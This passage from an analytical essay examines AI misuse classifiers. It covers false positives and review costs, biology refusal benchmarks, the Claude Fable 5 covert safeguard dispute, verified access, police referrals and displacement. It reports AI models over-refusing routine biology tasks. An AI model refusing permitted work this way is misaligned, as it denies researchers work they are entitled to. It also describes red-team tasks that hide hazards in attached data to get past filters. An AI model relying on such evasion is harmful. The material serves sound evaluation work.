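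But the argument doesn't show that precision was near the top of that range. The police said later evidence might confirm more of the alerts, but they didn't track whether it did. They could learn more by setting off fireworks and firing blanks at recorded times without telling the company's reviewers, much as an AI developer can plant test cases.

A police officer who searches a street for half an hour after a gunshot alert and finds nothing has still lost that time, whether or not somebody fired. Reviewers of AI safety flags also have cases they can't settle, since a person asking how a toxin works could be a student or a poisoner. A developer that publishes its classifier's precision should therefore report how many flags its reviewers confirmed, how many they ruled out and how many they left open.

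### Reviewers and the agencies that receive reports

In the earlier example, a classifier with a 1% false-positive rate flagged 10,077 of a million conversations, of which 78 were harmful. If a reviewer needs three minutes per flagged conversation, the work takes about 504 hours, or six and a half hours for every harmful conversation found. With a false-positive rate of 0.05%, it takes 29 hours, or 22 minutes for every harmful conversation found.

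Long runs of harmless cases can also make reviewers less accurate. People tend to miss a larger share of what they are searching for when it is rare, and a reviewer who has just dismissed a hundred flags may dismiss the next one too quickly.

Disturbing material can also harm reviewers, but much of it reaches them through correct flags. Social media moderators have developed post-traumatic stress from looking at violence and abuse all day. OpenAI's new classifier for child abuse images raises fewer false flags, which saves reviewers time, but they still see as much abuse as before.

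When a developer reports a user to an outside agency, the agency has to spend time on the report, and a mistaken one may lead to an investigation of an innocent person. American companies must report apparent child sexual abuse material that they know about and can be fined for failing to do so. A company that is unsure about an image therefore has a reason to report it, much as ShotSpotter had a reason to send an alert. The number of reports doesn't show how many were useful. For developers to learn that, agencies would have to tell them what became of each report.

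### Refusing ordinary biology

The other main harm from false alerts is to the users they block, and biologists have measured it most carefully. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 107 tasks written by 14 experts. Of these, 61 were routine analyses adapted from published research, and 46 were red-team tasks, which are invented requests with a hazard hidden in the details. One routine task asks for molecules that bind to a cobra toxin, which researchers look for when developing antivenom. One red-team task asks for help producing an unnamed protein, and only the attached sequence reveals that it is toxic.

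The researchers ran each task three times on 16 combinations of model and agent software, using ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the red-team tasks. Nearly every combination refused routine tasks more often than red-team tasks. Combinations that refused many tasks of one kind also refused many of the other (a correlation of 0.91), which suggests that alarming words triggered both kinds of refusal. Most refusals came from the provider's separate filter. For GPT-5.5, the filter blocked 40% of routine tasks and the model itself refused another 4%.

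This comparison makes filters look worse than they would in ordinary use, because the researchers designed the red-team tasks to get past a superficial check, and many of the routine tasks contain words such as "pathogen". Filters can do much better on openly dangerous requests. On another benchmark, *BioTIER* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly refused 96.4% of high-risk prompts. Wintermute and colleagues also say their routine tasks are not perfectly safe, so some refusals may be reasonable. Even so, their study shows that filters can refuse an honest scientist who names a hazard more often than an attacker who hides one in a data file.

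*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) keeps the wording constant across three versions of each of 47 protein-design tasks, changing only the target: a harmless human protein, one from a dangerous pathogen, or one from an organism or toxin under the tightest controls. The 19 models tested refused from 0.1% to 94.6% of the same prompts.

A good filter should refuse the riskiest version of a prompt much more often than the harmless one. Youden's J measures this as the share of risky prompts refused minus the share of harmless prompts refused. Grok 4.20 scored highest, at 0.787, although six other models refused more prompts overall. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions. Its extra refusals blocked harmless work without catching more of the riskiest prompts. Even the "risky" prompts are requests that a legitimate researcher might make, so refusing them can also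 block useful work.

### The Claude Fable 5 dispute

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, its classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using one model's answers to train another). If a classifier flagged a request, an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it instead and the user saw a notice. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company blocked almost all biology questions at first so it could release the model for other uses while refining the classifier.

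Fable 5's 319-page system card also disclosed that if a request appeared to concern developing advanced language models, a safeguard would weaken Fable's answer without notifying the user. The methods included altering the prompt and adjusting the model's internal activity.

Researchers and developers objected within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic apologised and said it would make the safeguard visible, though it kept the restriction. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* explains that flagged users would now learn when Claude was refusing their request or passing it to a weaker model. Anthropic also warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

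Uncertainty about the hidden safeguard was a particular complaint among safety researchers, because much of their work involves training and examining language models. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), an essay published the day after the launch, reports that almost none of the writer's friends in the field could tell whether their work would trigger the safeguard, so they were very reluctant to use Fable. After the safeguard became visible, a reader commented that Opus 4.8 had taken over while they were checking the mathematics in a published machine-learning paper.

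These anecdotes don't show how many researchers the classifiers wrongly stopped. But the reluctance is a harm that a false-positive rate doesn't measure, because it affects people whose requests no classifier flagged.

Security was one argument for hiding the safeguard. Some automated jailbreak tools try many versions of a request and use each response to improve the next version, so a notice shows an attacker which versions failed. But honest users need the same notice to report mistakes, and the essay argues that such reports have helped Anthropic make its classifiers more precise.

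The visible safeguards also interfered with outside testing. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5, because it refused some of their test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. If a tester counts the rerouted answers, the score partly reflects Opus 4.8's performance.

In August, Anthropic retrained the biology classifier, which reduced biology-related rerouting by about 85% in the company's own tests. Anthropic says it checked that the new version still generally catches harmful requests, but it gave no figure for misses. Outsiders can therefore see that legitimate users are rerouted less often, but not whether the classifier now misses more harmful requests.

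### How a low average hides a high rate

A false-positive rate is usually an average over all harmless traffic, which can be misleading if the mistakes fall mostly on one small profession. Suppose virologists account for 1,000 of a service's million harmless conversations:

| | Harmless conversations | Wrongly flagged | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 1,000 | 400 | 40% |
| Everyone else | 999,000 | 100 | 0.01% |
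| All users | 1,000,000 | 500 | 0.05% |

The developer can truthfully report a false-positive rate of 0.05% even though virologists can hardly use the service. Security researchers can have the same problem, because they study malware and look for weaknesses in software. If the developer bans accounts with several flags, it may ban these users first.

False alerts are a bigger problem for agents because agents work in many steps. If a classifier wrongly stops 5% of steps at random, an agent will finish a ten-step task only about 60% of the time.

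Anthropic expected its hidden safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If the affected organisations sent 0.1% of all traffic and the safeguard affected nobody else, it would have weakened about 30% of their answers. The true share may be lower, since organisations that develop language models probably use Claude more than most.

The 85% reduction in biology rerouting is also an average. Anthropic says the main gains are for everyday health questions, education and clinical work. Fable 5 still reroutes questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design, now to the newer Claude Opus 5, so a virologist may have noticed little improvement. Developers could show such differences between fields by publishing a false-positive rate for each one, using volunteers or verified accounts to identify the people who work in it.

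### Weighing blocked harm against blocked work

A developer can compare thresholds by putting the benefits and costs in the same units:

net benefit = harm prevented − (harmless cases blocked × cost of each) − cost of review

Suppose a fraud classifier screens a million conversations, 100 of them harmful. In this example, the dollar figures are invented: blocking a harmful conversation prevents $200 of losses on average, wrongly blocking a harmless one costs the user $2 of time, and reviewing a flag costs $1. The classifier has a recall of 78% and a false-positive rate of 0.05% at the high threshold, and 95% and 1% at the low threshold.

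| | High threshold | Low threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful conversations blocked | 78 | 95 |
| Harmless conversations blocked | 500 | 9,999 |
| Harm prevented | $15,600 | $19,000 |
| Cost to blocked users | $1,000 | $19,998 |
| Cost of review | $578 | $10,094 |
| Net benefit | $14,022 | −$11,092 |

Lowering the threshold catches more fraud but costs more than it saves. It blocks 17 more harmful conversations for an extra $28,514, or about $1,677 each, and would be worthwhile only if each block prevented more than that in losses.

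The result depends heavily on who gets blocked. If 400 of the 500 false blocks at the high threshold fall on security researchers who study phishing, and each loses an hour worth $100, the cost to blocked users rises from $1,000 to $40,200. The high threshold then also has a negative net benefit. Rerouting requests to a weaker model reduces this cost because the user still gets an answer.

The $200 must also be the harm that blocking prevents. If each fraud would cost its victim $400 but half of the blocked fraudsters succeed with another tool, each block prevents an average loss of only $200.

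For biological weapons, each block prevents a tiny chance of an enormous loss. If one blocked request in ten million would have led to an attack costing $1 trillion, each block prevents $100,000 of expected harm, and the low threshold is clearly better. If the chance is one in ten billion, each block prevents $100 and the high threshold is better. Anthropic's decision to block almost all biology at launch depends on a judgement about this chance, which nobody has measured.

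Changing the threshold helps only if the classifier generally scores harmful requests higher than harmless ones. LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* tested six freely available classifiers on 73 tasks from *BioSecBench-Refusal*. Mistral's Shieldstral gave the routine tasks an average danger score of 0.072 and the hidden threats 0.005. At its most aggressive threshold, it caught 24% of the threats and blocked more than half of the legitimate research. A classifier that scores requests in the wrong order needs better training or more information about the user.

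### Verified access and its critics

Verified-access programmes provide some of that information. The developer checks who a user is and what they work on, then relaxes safeguards for people who pass. A question about how a virus enters human cells is more likely to be innocent from a known vaccine laboratory than from an anonymous account, so the developer can set a higher threshold for the laboratory.

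OpenAI acknowledges in *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers". It now has a tier that lets vetted organisations use its main models for biology. OpenAI first released GPT-Rosalind, its specialised life sciences model, to selected business customers that could show legitimate research and strong security, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026). Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals access to several Claude models with more permissive biology safeguards. The company is also setting up a programme with the US government for research with its most capable class of models, according to its *Expanding support for scientists*.

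These programmes could remove many false blocks, but they tend to favour established institutions. OpenAI's special access programme, for example, was open only to selected institutions that already had service agreements with the company. A student or an independent researcher may have an equally good reason to ask but no institution to vouch for them. Applicants to OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* must also describe their organisation and intended uses, which some may not want to reveal before they publish or file a patent.

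Critics of the Fable 5 safeguards argued that a company can hold back competitors and academics by restricting AI research on its best model while using that model for its own research. Verified access reduces this problem if most legitimate applicants get in, but the company still decides who counts as legitimate. An outside body could make that decision or hear appeals.

Verification also doesn't guarantee that a user is harmless. The FBI concluded that a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001, and he would probably have passed most checks. An attacker could also steal a verified researcher's account. Developers therefore still need to monitor verified users, especially when relaxing filters for them.

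Verification can make a classifier's false-positive rate look better than it is. If a developer turns away a legitimate virologist who then stops using the service, the classifier has no request to flag, so the mistake does not appear in its statistics. Outsiders can't see this burden on legitimate users unless developers publish how many people apply for verification, how many they reject and how long the decisions take.

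## What happens after a flag?

A correct flag prevents harm only if someone acts on it and the action works. In 2013 Chicago's police had a list of people at high risk of gun violence but no clear plan for using it. In 2025 OpenAI banned a ChatGPT user but did not tell the police, and the user went on to kill eight people. Warning messages, a much milder response, may discourage some people from searching for abuse material, though the best field evaluation had no randomised control.

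### Chicago's list of people at risk

The Strategic Subjects List ranked people with arrest records by their risk of involvement in gun violence. Its first version used only the number of homicide victims among the people arrested with each person and the number among those people's own co-arrestees. Police reviewers adjusted the ranking and sent 426 names to district commanders in March 2013.

*Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) followed the 426 people on the list for a year. The police would not choose people for the list at random, but they had left some high-scoring people off it, which gave the researchers a comparison group. Among 17,754 people with at least one link to a homicide victim, the researchers gave the most weight to those who resembled the listed people in age, arrest history and risk score. The weighted group had an effective sample size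 of about 273. Its average risk score was still lower than that of the listed people (209 against 269), so the researchers adjusted for that difference too.

The table shows how likely each outcome was for listed people relative to the comparison group, where 1 means no difference. The ranges are calculated from the study's standard errors.

| Outcome within a year | Relative likelihood | Plausible range |
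|---|---|---|
| Victim of a shooting | 0.80 | 0.37 to 1.75 |
| Victim of a homicide | 1.04 | 0.28 to 3.85 |
| Arrest for a shooting | 2.88 | 1.24 to 6.70 |
| Arrest for a homicide | 1.57 | 0.64 to 3.89 |

The study found no sign that the list protected anyone, although it was too small to rule out even a halving of the risk of being shot. The only significant difference was in arrests for shootings, which involved nine listed people and five in the matched group. The police told the researchers that they searched the list for suspects after a shooting, which would explain the extra arrests. The researchers found little evidence for another possible explanation, that being on the list made people more violent. The difference in arrests of all kinds was not significant, although Privacy International's *Chicago violence prediction list fails to deliver* reports that listed people were arrested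 more often.

Commanders received almost no guidance on what to do with the names. In seven of the 22 districts they sent officers to find the people on the list, in ten they told officers to make contact if they happened to notice one, and in five they did some of both. Only one district had a formal programme, in which the commander and a charity worker visited people to tell them about their risk. The researchers also watched 48 presentations at the department's performance meetings, and the list did not come up in more than two thirds of them. Officers recorded more contacts with listed people, but nobody had told them what to say. John Hollywood, one of the researchers, told ABC7 Chicago that if police just hand out a list, "no one should be surprised there wasn't a lot of results".

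The police department replied, correctly, that the study had not examined the predictive model. But the first model was also weak. Listed people were 233 times as likely as the average resident to die in a homicide, yet only three of the year's 405 victims were on the list. Even a response that saved every listed person would have cut the city's homicides by less than 1%. The model's developers later reported that 29% of the 400 people ranked highest by an improved version were involved in gun violence within 18 months. That is a much better prediction, but officers would still need an effective way to act on it.

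One better response is focused deterrence, in which police and community figures warn members of violent groups directly about the consequences of further violence. A review that Saunders and colleagues cite found such programmes promising. Police and residents chose the people for those programmes without an algorithm. The Chicago list also mixed people likely to be shot with people likely to shoot, and the two groups need different kinds of attention. An AI developer's flags for violence can have the same problem if they combine people planning an attack with people afraid of one.

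### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The attacker killed their mother and half-brother, then five students and an educator at the secondary school, according to Q107's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity flagged internally 7 months before tragedy*. The attacker then died by suicide. Later that month, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI had flagged and banned the attacker's ChatGPT account the previous June without telling the police.

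OpenAI explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister from its vice president of global policy (O'Leary, 2026). According to the letter, an automated system detected the account and passed it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether the user had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. They banned the account but did not refer it to the police because they saw no "credible and imminent planning" of violence, which was then the threshold for a referral.

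The ban did not keep the attacker off ChatGPT. OpenAI had a system for recognising banned users who return, but the company discovered a second account only after the attacker's name became public. CIPPIC, a Canadian law clinic, says the attacker kept using ChatGPT through various accounts after the ban.

OpenAI has since loosened its criteria. A user no longer has to reveal a target, a method and a time before the company will consider a referral, and experts in mental health and behaviour help assess difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the account under the new rules if it discovered it today. The company also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of returning users and regular checks of the thresholds in its automated systems.

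The letter says the work with outside experts began "several months ago", so at least some of it came before the attack. If OpenAI had rechecked the accounts it had banned against the new criteria, it might have referred this one in time. Other developers could do the same whenever they change their rules, since they already have the flags.

The New York Times (2026) reported that victims' families filed seven lawsuits in April and survivors filed another 30 around the start of September. The plaintiffs argue that OpenAI should have told the police when it closed the account. Their claims do not establish what the police would have done with the information.

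OpenAI's classifier flagged a dangerous user months before the attack and a reviewer confirmed the violation, so this would count as a correct flag in a test set. The safeguards failed afterwards, because the company's response left the attacker free to open another account and nobody outside OpenAI knew about the warning signs.

Nobody can say whether a referral would have stopped the attack. Police might have intervened effectively or found no grounds to act, and any effect of a visit in June would have had to last until February. The case also doesn't show how often such a flag precedes violence. It became public because an attack followed, while similar accounts whose owners never hurt anyone don't make the news. To judge whether the old threshold was unreasonable, researchers would need to know how many accounts OpenAI's reviewers considered for referral, how many they declined to refer,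 and what the owners did next.

### What 200 police referrals can show

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026 and says they are helping to disrupt violent plots. But Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company did not say how many referrals led to arrests, how many concerned a threat to a particular person, or how the total compared with earlier quarters.

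OpenAI supported its statement with links to two news stories, one about a cyberstalking case in Florida and the other about a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's justice ministry, and the police arrested him. He spent 54 days in custody before his release on 13 August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and objects that investigators received the man's messages without ChatGPT's replies.

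The Brazilian case shows that a flag can lead to police action in another country. The arrest may have saved a child's life, but one arrest cannot show how often referrals prevent violence. Judging by the dates, it happened around 20 June, before the quarter in which OpenAI made the 200 referrals.

The benefit of those referrals depends on how many of the people referred would otherwise have attacked someone and what share of those attacks police prevent, and both numbers are unknown. If one in 50 would have attacked and police prevent one in four of those attacks, 200 referrals every three months prevent one attack in that time. If only one in 5,000 would have attacked, the same rate of referrals prevents one attack every 25 years, and nearly all of them lead police to people who would not have hurt anyone.

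OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027, on violence prevention and how well its safeguards work. It has not said which figures the report will include. A count of referrals alone would leave both numbers unknown.

### Choosing a response

The common responses to a flag are refusing the request, warning the user, suspending the account, banning it and, most drastically, referring the case to the police.

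| Response | What it can prevent | Main weakness | Cost if the flag is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The harmful answer | The user can reword the request | One lost answer |
| Warning | Later attempts, if the user takes it seriously | The user can ignore it | Annoyance or alarm |
| Suspension | Use of the account for a limited time | The user can wait or use another account | Hours or days without the service |
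| Ban | Further use of the account | The user can open a new one | Loss of the account and saved work |
| Police referral | Violence outside the service | Police may be unable to act | Investigation of an innocent person |

A response that does little harm when a flag is wrong can be worthwhile even if most flags are wrong. Saunders and colleagues argue that false positives on Chicago's list matter little if they lead to an inexpensive offer of help, but a great deal if they lead to something invasive. The response breaks even when precision, the share of flags that are correct, equals c ÷ (b + c), where b is the average harm the response prevents when the flag is correct and c is the loss it causes when the flag is wrong.

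In an invented example, a warning prevents $20 of harm on average when the flag is correct and causes an innocent user 10 cents' worth of annoyance when it is wrong. The warning is worthwhile if more than about 0.5% of flags are correct. If a police referral prevents $20,000 of harm when the flag is correct but causes $5,000 worth of distress and wasted police time when it is wrong, more than 20% of flags must be correct for the referral to be worthwhile. A developer should therefore set a different threshold for each response. For example, one classifier can trigger a warning at a low score and a human review at a high one.

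OpenAI has recently added responses between a refusal and a ban. According to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026), ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation if the user fixates on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account if this happens several times. Since July, OpenAI has also alerted parents with linked accounts if it closes their teenager's account over violence. Unlike the company's reviewers, a parent may know whether the teenager has access to a gun or has been behaving differently, so an alert could be useful in cases that would not justify calling the police. It will not help if the teenager is afraid of that parent.

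Closing an account also stops the developer from seeing what its owner is doing. Leaving it open under close watch might reveal whether a threat is serious, but the user could keep getting help from the model. As a compromise, the developer can block the dangerous answers and keep reviewing the account, at least until someone has decided whether to refer it.

### Do warning messages discourage people?

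The largest field test of warnings for this kind of misuse ran on Pornhub in the UK. From February 2021, anyone who entered a search term associated with child sexual abuse material saw a warning that such material is illegal and a referral to Stop It Now, an anonymous support service. In March 2022 the site added a chatbot that offered the same help through buttons and prewritten answers.

In *reThink Chatbot Evaluation*, Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues (2024), most of them at the University of Tasmania, analysed data up to August 2023. The site displayed the warning at least 4.4 million times. The researchers concluded that the project reduced searches for abuse material on the site. Their three main pieces of evidence were that most warned sessions contained only one such search, such searches declined over the two years, and users made fewer of them when the chatbot was on.

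About 82% of the 2.2 million warned sessions in one year of data triggered a single warning, and the evaluators describe these users as having stopped. But some of them might have searched only once anyway, especially since some of the terms were ambiguous and people could enter them by accident. Someone who switched to another device or a private browser window would also appear as a new session, so a user who saw ten warnings this way could be counted as ten people who stopped after one. In a much smaller group of 5,637 sessions, the warnings seemed to have no effect.

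The decline over two years is also hard to attribute to the project, because the company that runs Pornhub had other measures against abuse material and the study had no similar site without warnings for comparison. The data did not go back before February 2021, so the study could not compare periods with and without warnings.

The third piece of evidence is better because the site turned the chatbot on and then, for about four weeks, off again. The evaluators compared the same month in three years:

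| | July 2021 | July 2022 | July 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What users saw | Warning | Warning and chatbot | Reworded warning |
| Searches that triggered a warning, per 100,000 | 101 | 80 | 88 |

The rate fell by about 20% between the first two Julys. If the chatbot had caused the whole fall, and its effect ended when the site removed it, the rate should have returned to about 101 in July 2023, but it recovered only about a third of the way. This suggests that the chatbot's effect was roughly 8% and that something else, such as a general decline in these searches, caused the rest of the fall. The effect could be larger if the chatbot persuaded some people to stop for good. It could also be zero, because the site changed the warning's wording twice in the two months before it switched the chatbot off. When the chatbot came back in August, the rate was not significantly different from the rate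 with the warning alone, although that comparison covers only a few weeks.

Few users sought help. The chatbot appeared about 2.8 million times, and users asked it for more information 1,656 times, or about once per 1,700 displays. They clicked through to the Stop It Now website 490 times. The helpline identified 46 people who had probably come because of the project, and they contacted it at least 68 times. Some wanted support to change their behaviour, while others only wanted help removing the warning from their screen. Reaching even a few dozen people could justify such a cheap measure if some of them would otherwise have abused a child, but the study did not follow them up.

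Interest in the chatbot fell sharply after the first three months, perhaps because the same people kept seeing the same message. The evaluators suggest occasionally changing its content. They also acknowledge that some people who stopped searching on Pornhub may have looked on another site instead.

A randomised trial could have separated these explanations. The site could have shown the chatbot to a random half of the users who triggered a warning and compared how often each half searched again. Everyone would still have seen the warning, so nobody would have lost that basic protection.

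### ChatGPT's warnings and 24-hour suspensions

In November 2026 OpenAI introduced a stronger version of this response in ChatGPT. Newsroom America reports that a user who tries to find child abuse material sees a warning that explains the consequences and suggests where to get help. OpenAI also deletes the conversation and suspends the user's access to ChatGPT for 24 hours, except for specialist support. If the user keeps trying, OpenAI may impose longer suspensions, close the account or report the user to the authorities. Joel Scanlan, who led the Pornhub evaluation, was one of the outside experts who advised OpenAI.

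The Pornhub results are only a rough guide to what these measures will achieve. People could keep using Pornhub straight after the warning, and many watched legal videos, while a ChatGPT user loses access for a day. Losing access and learning that the company has noticed them may deter users more than a message would, but it may also push them to another account. OpenAI can measure the effect better than Pornhub could, because it can follow an account over several months instead of relying on browser sessions.

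The most useful figure would be the share of suspended users who make another confirmed attempt within, say, 90 days. OpenAI should start counting when the user regains access, since nobody can break the rules on a locked account. It should also look for new accounts with the same phone number, payment card or device, because a user who returns under another name would otherwise appear to have stopped.

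That share means little without a comparison. OpenAI could randomly assign first-time offenders to a one-day or seven-day suspension, or to different wordings of the warning. If 10% of users normally try again within 90 days, the company would need about 3,200 users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop to 8%. The trial would show which version works better, but not how either compares with doing nothing.

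Comparing flag counts before and after November would be much weaker, because OpenAI announced its new image classifier on the same day as the warnings, and a new classifier can change the count by itself.

### How to measure the response

Three measures cover most of what happens after a flag: the share of correct flags that lead to action, the time between flag and action, and how often people offend again after each type of response. Developers can calculate all three from their own records, but each can be misleading.

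The average delay usually leaves out flags that nobody acted on. Suppose a monitor raises 1,000 correct flags. Reviewers act on 600 within an hour and another 100 within a week, and never reach the other 300. The median delay among the flags they handled is less than an hour, but 40% of all the correct flags had no response within an hour. The share of correct flags acted on before a deadline is more informative, especially if the deadline depends on the type of harm, because a phishing campaign may be over in an hour while someone planning an attack may take months.

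Neither the share of flags that lead to action nor the speed of that action shows whether the action was adequate. The flag on the Tumbler Ridge account would have counted as one that led to action, because OpenAI banned the account.

Repeat offending comes closer to measuring that, but developers tend to give the harshest responses to the worst offenders. In this invented example, a developer warns 1,000 users and suspends another 1,000:

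| | Warned users who offended again | Suspended users who offended again |
|---|---|---|
| Minor violations | 90 of 900 (10%) | 8 of 100 (8%) |
| Serious violations | 50 of 100 (50%) | 360 of 900 (40%) |
| All violations | 140 of 1,000 (14%) | 368 of 1,000 (37%) |

Suspension works better for both minor and serious violations, yet suspended users offend again more than twice as often overall because most of them had committed serious violations. A manager who saw only the overall rates might abandon the better response. Splitting the figures by severity corrects the comparison here, but in practice reviewers also base their decisions on details missing from the records. Assigning responses at random avoids this problem, at least for violations where either response would be acceptable.

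A developer's own records don't show what happens after it refers someone to the police. Police would have to report back whether they found the person, whether they already knew about them and what action they took. To check its threshold for referral, the developer would also need to know what happened to people its reviewers considered referring but did not. An independent researcher could check both groups against later criminal charges and publish only the totals, so that the developer would not have to give police the names of people it had decided not to report.

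## Do blocked users give up or go elsewhere?

A fraudster who is refused or banned can carry on by opening a new account, waiting, rewording the request or switching to another company's model. All of these are displacement, because the harm moves instead of stopping. The opposite is diffusion of benefits, in which harm also decreases somewhere the safeguard doesn't cover. This can happen if fraudsters wrongly believe that the safeguard covers other services too.

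### Moving around the corner in Jersey City

Most policing studies look for displacement only after they have found that crime fell in the target area. Weisburd, Wyckoff and colleagues (2010), in *The Police Foundation Displacement and Diffusion Study*, describe a study in Jersey City, New Jersey, that they designed to detect it. Their full results had appeared in 2006 as *Does crime just move around the corner?*

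The researchers chose two small target areas, one with street prostitution and one with drug dealing and violence. They drew two catchment areas around each, one next to the target and one farther out. They looked for places with enough crime nearby for a drop to be noticeable, but not so much that an influx would go unnoticed. Police then concentrated on the targets. In the drug area, nine officers replaced the usual two. Officers had to justify any arrest they made in a catchment area, so that extra policing there would not hide displacement.

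Twelve trained observers made more than 6,000 observations, each of a single block for 20 minutes. In the first month, visible prostitution fell by almost 70% in the area targeted for prostitution, and drug activity fell by 55% in the area targeted for drugs. Both also fell in the nearby catchment areas. After adjustment for citywide trends, prostitution there fell by 38% to 64%, depending on the area and period. Drug activity there fell by 33% to 80%, but it was so low to begin with that these declines were not statistically significant.

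The researchers also interviewed 98 people arrested in the target areas. Only three people involved in prostitution (9.7%) and six drug arrestees (11.8%) said they had moved their activities elsewhere. Most lived close by and knew the area, and dealers expected violence if they sold on someone else's turf. Changing methods was more common. Some prostitutes arranged meetings with clients in advance instead of waiting on the street, and several worked very late at night or early in the morning.

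These interviews probably understate movement, because people who had left the target area were less likely to be arrested there. The observers also couldn't see activity that had moved indoors or across the city. The study covered only two sites and had no comparison sites, although the citywide adjustment partly makes up for that.

Larger reviews reached similar conclusions. Braga, Turchan and colleagues (2019), in *Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime*, reviewed 65 studies of hot-spot policing, which concentrates officers on small places with a lot of crime. Of 78 tests, 62 found noteworthy reductions in crime or disorder. The average effect was small, and smaller still in randomised trials. Crime in the surrounding areas was more likely to fall than to rise, a conclusion that Braga and Weisburd (2020) repeat. There are exceptions, such as a study by Blattman and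 colleagues that found modest displacement. 3ie, an organisation that assesses evidence reviews, gave a confidence rating of "low" to an earlier review of displacement by Bowers, Johnson and colleagues (2011), *Spatial displacement and diffusion of benefits among geographically focused policing initiatives*.

Displacement is also hard to detect. Suppose patrols prevent 20 burglaries in a hot spot, but ten of those burglaries happen instead in surrounding streets that normally have 400. Half of the benefit is lost, and a single study would probably not detect the loss, because chance alone often moves a count of 400 by 20 in either direction.

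### The weighted displacement quotient

Kate Bowers and Shane Johnson devised a simple measure of displacement in 2003, which Cahill (2011), in *Using the Weighted Displacement Quotient To Explore Crime Displacement*, explains and applies. It compares crime in a target area (A), a buffer around it (B) and a control area that the programme should not affect (C), before (0) and after (1):

weighted displacement quotient = (B1/C1 − B0/C0) ÷ (A1/C1 − A0/C0)

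In this invented example, crime rises by 20% in the control area, so we would expect it to rise by 20% in the target and buffer areas too.

| | Before | After | Expected without the programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target (A) | 200 | 150 | 240 |
| Buffer (B) | 100 | 130 | 120 |
| Control (C) | 1,000 | 1,200 | 1,200 |

The numerator is 130/1,200 − 100/1,000, or 0.0083, and the denominator is 150/1,200 − 200/1,000, or −0.075, so the quotient is about −0.11. As the last column shows, the target had 90 fewer crimes than expected and the buffer had ten more. Dividing 10 by 90 also gives 0.11, which means that about one prevented crime in nine reappeared nearby, leaving a net reduction of 80.

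A negative quotient indicates displacement, and a positive one indicates diffusion. At −1, the buffer gains as many crimes as the target loses, so the programme does not reduce crime overall. Below −1, total crime rises. Above 1, crime falls more in the buffer than in the target.

These readings hold only if the target area improved relative to the control. If it got worse, the bottom of the fraction becomes positive and the signs reverse. If it barely changed, dividing by a number close to zero can produce a huge, meaningless quotient. Cahill also stresses that the measure is descriptive. It doesn't show whether chance could explain the result.

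The answer can depend on where the researcher draws the buffer. Cahill used two rings around redeveloped public housing, one reaching 1,000 feet from the site and the other covering the next 1,000 feet. The quotients consistently indicated diffusion in Washington but were mixed in Milwaukee, where some indicated displacement.

### The buffers around an AI model

For an AI safeguard, the buffers are other accounts and other models. Suppose a developer bans a group of fraudsters who would have run 1,000 phishing campaigns over the next month. They run 700 anyway:

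| Where the campaigns move | Campaigns | Quotient so far | Who could count them |
|---|---|---|---|
| New accounts on the same model | 200 | −0.20 | The developer, if it recognises the users |
| New accounts on the developer's older models | 150 | −0.35 | The developer, if it recognises the users |
| Rival services | 250 | −0.60 | The rivals |
| Openly downloadable models | 100 | −0.70 | Probably nobody |

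A developer that watched only the banned accounts would conclude that it had prevented 1,000 campaigns. If it also searched its own services thoroughly, it would lower its estimate to 650, but the true figure is 300. To get closer to the true figure, the developer would have to give its rivals identifying details of the banned users, such as payment cards or web domains, and ask how much activity they found.

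AI users can probably move more easily than the policing results suggest. A drug dealer who moves to another corner risks violence, while a fraudster can sign up for another chatbot in minutes. Diffusion may also be weaker online. In Jersey City it came partly from arrests, which took offenders off the streets, whereas banned users remain free to try elsewhere. Offenders there also overestimated how far the crackdown extended, and banned AI users might do the same, especially if they know that companies share information about abuse.

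### What happened when Reddit closed two communities

Online communities are a closer comparison than street corners. Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues (2020) followed two groups that Reddit shut down, in *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* Reddit banned r/Incels, an anti-feminist forum for men who believed their looks doomed them to rejection, in November 2017. In February 2020 it stopped most members from posting in r/The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump that critics denounced as racist. Leading members of both groups set up separate websites and encouraged the others to follow.

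The researchers compared 120 days of posts on Reddit with 120 days on the new sites. They fitted a straight line to the daily figures on each side of the move, leaving out the 15 days immediately before and after, and measured the jump from one line to the other. The table gives each jump as a percentage of the daily average before the move.

| | The_Donald | Incels |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomers | −30% | −150% |
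| Active users | −65% | −116% |
| Posts | −55% | −73% |
| Posts per active user | +31% | +123% |

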